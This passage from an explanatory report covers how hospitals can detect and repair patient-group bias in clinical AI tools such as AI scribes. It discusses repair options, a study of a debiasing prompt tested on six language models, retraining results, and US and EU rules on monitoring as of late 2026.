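### Limiting the harm

How fast to act depends on the speed and size of the change. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that a sudden, large deterioration in a diagnostic or triage system may justify suspending it, investigating urgently and notifying the authorities. For a small, gradual deterioration in a screening or decision-support system, closer monitoring and a planned correction may be enough.

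The invented hospital could switch the scribe off for interpreter visits, but clinicians would then have to write every note from those visits themselves. It could instead have a second person check each draft against the recording. Checking 2,000 notes a month at five minutes each would take about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. If the checker caught 80% of the 160 serious errors, 128 would never reach a chart, more than twice the 60 errors the new gap added.

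The hospital also has to consider patients it has already treated. If the alarm took three months, the scribe wrote 6,000 interpreter notes before it sounded, with about 480 serious errors, 180 more than at the earlier error rate. Reading them all would take 500 hours, so it makes sense to start with allergies, drug doses and tests that needed follow-up. Under the US civil rights rules in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), officials who find that a hospital has discriminated can require remedies for people who are no longer its patients.

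### The repairs open to a hospital

When a hospital rents an AI scribe, it often depends on two companies, the vendor that sells the product and the provider that runs the language model inside it. Either company may control a setting that the hospital wants to change.

| Repair | Does it depend on a company? | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restore an earlier version | Yes, if the model is rented. No, if the hospital runs the model itself and kept a copy | Old faults return, and improvements for other patients disappear |
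| Change the instructions | Only if the vendor controls them | One gap narrows and another widens |
| Filter the inputs | Partly: the hospital needs access to what the software sends | The model loses facts it needs, or infers the patient's identity anyway |
| Restrict the use | Rarely | The affected group loses the tool's benefits |
| Withdraw the tool | No | Care returns to people, whose decisions may have gaps of their own |

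If an update caused the gap, the most direct repair is to restore an earlier version. A hospital that rents its model can rely on this repair least, because the provider may already have retired that version or changed how it serves it.

Filtering out a patient's race prevents a model from reacting to the word, but removing information can also make a model less fair. The glaucoma model that did not use sex had a larger gap between the sexes than the version that did, and the small models that Adappanavar and colleagues tested became less fair when they received less of the record. Removing a previous clinician's stigmatising phrases is safer than removing clinical facts, although "non-compliant" may be the only sign in the record that a patient cannot afford the medicine.

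### When a changed instruction misfires

The easiest repair is to give the model a new instruction. Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, tested one on six models in November and December 2025. They wrote two epilepsy cases, one asking for a diagnosis and one asking whether to change the treatment. Each case had an affluent version and a poor version with the same clinical facts. In the diagnostic case, the affluent patient was a male banker from Texas and the poor patient was an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothing. The instruction was to consider the answer with all irrelevant facts removed. Each model answered each version ten times with the instruction and ten times without it, for a total of 480 answers.

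On average, the instruction helped. The gap in correct diagnoses fell from 45 to 27 percentage points, and the gap in correct treatment advice from 25 to 8. Accuracy also rose, from 36% to 55% for diagnosis and from 51% to 63% for treatment. But the averages conceal large differences between models in the diagnostic case:

| Model | Correct without the instruction (affluent / poor) | Correct with it (affluent / poor) |
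|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% / 50% | 100% / 100% |
| Grok 4.1 | 60% / 0% | 10% / 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% / 30% | 100% / 0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 40% / 0% | 80% / 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% / 0% | 20% / 0% |

Gemini and GPT-5.2 improved for both patients. Grok's gap almost closed too, but only because it now got most answers wrong for both. The gap widened in the other three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose diagnostic gap grew from 70 to 100 points. The same instruction narrowed its treatment gap from 80 to 10, so a hospital that tested the repair only on treatment would have approved it.

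With ten runs per version, some of this may be chance. Sonnet went from three correct answers in ten to none. If the instruction had no effect, three correct answers among 20 runs would all fall in the ten without it about one time in ten. Gemini went from no correct answers to ten, a change far too large to be chance. The study is therefore better evidence that an instruction can work than that it can do harm, but a hospital can't assume it will work on its own model.

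The cases differed in more than wealth. The poor patient was always a woman from another country, and non-epileptic seizures are more common in women, so sex may explain part of the diagnostic gap. Each task had only one case, and the researchers used the models' public websites rather than hospital software.

### What updating does to individual patients

Hospitals that run their own models can try to repair them by retraining. In the surgical models, retraining narrowed some gaps and left others wider than they would have been without it. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of retraining conventional models that predicted the weeks in which patients would have repeated episodes of very high blood sugar. The data covered 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes and were divided into six batches by date.

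The researchers left one model alone, retrained another on the latest batch only, and retrained a third on all past data. A fourth, retrained on a random sample of past data, gave results close to the third's. The average gaps in sensitivity, in percentage points, were:

| Groups compared | No updating | Latest batch only | All past data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 21 | 13 | 16 |
| Age | 16 | 17 | 12 |
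| Carer's education | 25 | 20 | 17 |
| Household income | 19 | 19 | 17 |

Retraining on all past data narrowed all four gaps and raised the average AUROC from about 0.60 to 0.65, which is still weak. But not every measure improved, and the AUROC gap by education grew from 0.07 to 0.10. Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on the latest batch alone consistently widened disparities, but these averages do not support that for sex, where it produced the smallest gap of all.

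An update can also change the answer for a particular patient while average accuracy stays the same. Up to 7% of predictions flipped from one version to the next. Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of children from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. If each group had about 250 children, those rates amount to 13 and 9 children, a difference that chance could easily explain.

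Bilionis and colleagues also tested a form of restricted use, in which the software gave no prediction for patients unlike those in its training data. This generally improved performance on the remaining patients, but while it narrowed the gaps by income in one dataset, it widened the sensitivity gap by age in another. The software also withheld predictions more often from lower-income children, 8.4% of whom went without one in more than a tenth of their weeks, compared with 5.3% of higher-income children. A hospital that restricts a tool to the patients it handles well should record which patients lose access to it.

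### Testing the repair

The measured gap often shrinks after an alarm even if the repair did nothing. Suppose the true gap is three points, and one month chance pushes the measured gap to six, which sets off the alarm. The next month's figure will probably be nearer three, and the repair will seem to have removed half the bias. The confirmed gap from the fresh notes is therefore a better baseline for judging the repair than the gap that set off the alarm.

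The hospital should rerun all the paired cases, including those for decisions and groups that showed no problem before. Sonnet's results show why retesting only the repaired decision is not enough. The hospital should also add some new cases, because an engineer who adjusts an instruction until the model passes the same set of cases may have corrected the problem only for those cases.

Live notes take longer. At the usual 200 interpreter notes a month, the invented hospital would need more than five months to rule out a gap of two points. If the second person who checks all 2,000 drafts also records the errors in them, the hospital can do it in about one month. It should keep these temporary checks in place until then.

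### What the rules require in December 2026

No US federal rule in force expressly requires a hospital or a vendor to measure a clinical language model's outputs by patient group after release. The main rules and guidance compare as follows:

| Rule or guidance | Who has the duty | Measurement by group | After release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 rule, 45 CFR 92.210 | Hospitals, clinics and insurers with federal health funding | Not expressly | Yes, an ongoing duty | In force |
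| Transparency rule for health record software | Software developers | Disclosure only | Disclosure of monitoring plans | Repeal takes effect from late December 2026 |
| FDA device rules | Manufacturers of medical devices | No general duty | Yes, for devices | In force, but many language tools are not devices |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Hospitals | Recommends assessing bias | Recommends monitoring | Voluntary |
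| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly providers, partly hospitals | Implied, not spelled out | Yes | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

### The nondiscrimination rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010, bans discrimination in federally funded health care. The regulation in eCFR applies this to "patient care decision support tools", meaning anything used to support clinical decisions, automated or not. It has three parts:

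- Hospitals must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through such tools.
- They have an "ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to identify uses of tools with inputs that measure any of these characteristics.
- They must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool they identify.

A triage model clearly supports clinical decisions, but it is harder to say whether a scribe that only drafts notes does. The rule's reference to inputs is also hard to apply to language models. A note that begins "45-year-old Black woman" arguably contains such inputs, but a model may respond to dialect even if no one has entered a race. DLA Piper (2024), a law firm, notes that the rule did not directly address implicit bias. The cost-based program that Obermeyer and colleagues examined did not use race, so the duty to identify tools might not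 have covered it, though the general ban would still apply.

The list of characteristics leaves out income, insurance and homelessness, which account for many of the differences in published tests. It does cover many patients who need interpreters, because the rule defines national origin to include linguistic characteristics.

The Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces the rule. Its January 2025 letter, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies*, sets out what reasonable efforts might include. The letter suggests auditing tools in real use and monitoring them for discrimination, but requires neither. The office would judge each case by factors such as the hospital's size and whether it had a process for evaluating its tools.

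In October 2025, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule, and in June 2026, HHS (2026) told hospitals about the ruling. The provisions listed in the Federal Register (2026) notice concern gender identity and related matters, and do not include section 92.210.

In July 2026, HHS ended "disparate-impact" liability under Title VI, the older civil rights law on race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact means that a practice harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. LeadingAge, an association of aged-care providers, notes that the change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its grounds and enforcement procedures from Title VI, so it is unclear how far officials would now pursue an unintended racial gap under 92.210.

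The change matters a great deal because output bias is seldom intentional. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, as evidence of intent, so a hospital's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to measure. But a hospital that finds a gap and repairs it has a good answer to any accusation of intent, unlike one that ignores complaints. The change may also make some repairs riskier, such as an instruction to raise the urgency rating of every Black patient, which treats people differently by race. Correcting the scribe's omissions in all notes avoids that problem.

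### Transparency, devices and accreditation

Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes. These facts cover the tool's training data, validation, known risks and maintenance, including how the developer monitors fairness over time. The regulation doesn't require the monitoring to show a particular result, but it lets hospitals see whether the developer monitors fairness at all.

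The government is now removing this requirement, along with a duty on developers to manage the tools' risks. ONC published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October. Most of it takes effect 60 days later, and some parts follow on 1 January 2027. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, confirms that the rule eliminates these disclosures, commonly called "model cards". ONC had also proposed to remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria but removed only 14, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.

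According to the law firm Reed Smith, the agency proposed the change because the cards had no demonstrated clinical utility. That may be true for doctors, who are unlikely to read 31 facts about an alert during a visit. The argument is weaker for the staff who buy and monitor the tool, because the cards gave them free information that they must now ask for in a contract.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software only if it counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software that supports a clinician's decision if it meets several conditions, including that the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA explains these conditions in guidance it revised in January 2026. Whether a language model counts as a device therefore depends on what its maker intends it to do. Software that only drafts documentation generally isn't a device, but software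 that diagnoses patients directly is much more likely to be one.

For devices, the FDA accepts a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer describes future updates in advance. Rotalinti and colleagues explain that the plan covers how the manufacturer will validate each change and reverse any that makes performance worse. This is close to what a hospital needs after an alarm, but Bilionis and colleagues note that few approved AI devices report any retraining after release. In September 2025, the FDA also asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, but this request does not require anyone to measure it.

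The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) in September 2025. The guidance recommends ongoing quality monitoring, assessment of risk and bias, and confidential reporting of safety events. It is the closest thing to a description of the monitoring a hospital should do, but it is voluntary and sets no fairness measure or threshold.

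### The European Union

The EU's AI Act goes further on monitoring after release. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, and to check that the system still complies with the Act. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

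The monitoring article does not mention patient groups. A duty to monitor differences between them is implied, because the requirements that a provider must keep meeting include examining training and test data for bias. The instructions for use must also, where appropriate, describe performance for specific groups. A provider could argue that these requirements do not oblige it to measure a fairness gap every month. Hospitals in several EU countries also do not record patients' ethnicity, which would make a racial gap hard to measure even if the law required it.

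These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists by name, including emergency patient triage. The later date covers AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The high-risk duties would not apply to a scribe that falls into neither category. EU device law already requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale, but does not specifically require them to compare patient groups.

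### Who should have to look

The main argument for placing the duty on providers and vendors is that they know when a model changes and can repair it for every customer at once. If 500 hospitals use the same scribe, one paired test by the vendor could replace 500 separate ones. Rotalinti and colleagues report that emerging guidance puts the main responsibility on providers and vendors. But a vendor usually can't see which patients need interpreters, and the company that runs the underlying model may not know that someone uses it for triage. A vendor also has a commercial reason not to look hard for bias.

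Hospitals hold the records, know which groups their patients belong to and see the consequences of bias. They also control many of its causes, such as a new template or a different interpreting service, which supports the civil rights office's focus on how hospitals use a tool. But small sites may have too few patients, as well as too little money, to do the monitoring. A clinic with 20 interpreter visits a month would need almost three years to collect the 690 notes that the invented hospital's test requires. Even if it found the gap, it could not restore a model that its provider had retired.

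A regulator could combine results from many clinics and compel companies to disclose what they know. Olsen (2026), in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*, reports that the health sector asked HHS for help of this kind, with governance and with evaluating AI tools. But Rotalinti and colleagues point out that regulators usually check that someone else is monitoring a product continuously, rather than doing it themselves. Rules can also disappear quickly, as the US transparency requirement did after less than two years.

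It seems best to give each duty to whoever has the information needed to carry it out. Vendors should run paired tests before every change and publish the results by group. Hospitals should measure live outputs, because nobody else can link them to patients. Regulators should require both and pool the figures from hospitals too small to detect a gap alone. Making hospitals solely responsible would be the worst arrangement, since the smallest ones could not do what was required of them.

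US hospitals can already write part of this into contracts by requiring notice of every change, a version number with each output and continued access to the previous version. A right to return to that version within 30 days would usually expire before the alarm sounded, because the invented hospital's CUSUM takes a little over three months on average to detect a three-point gap.
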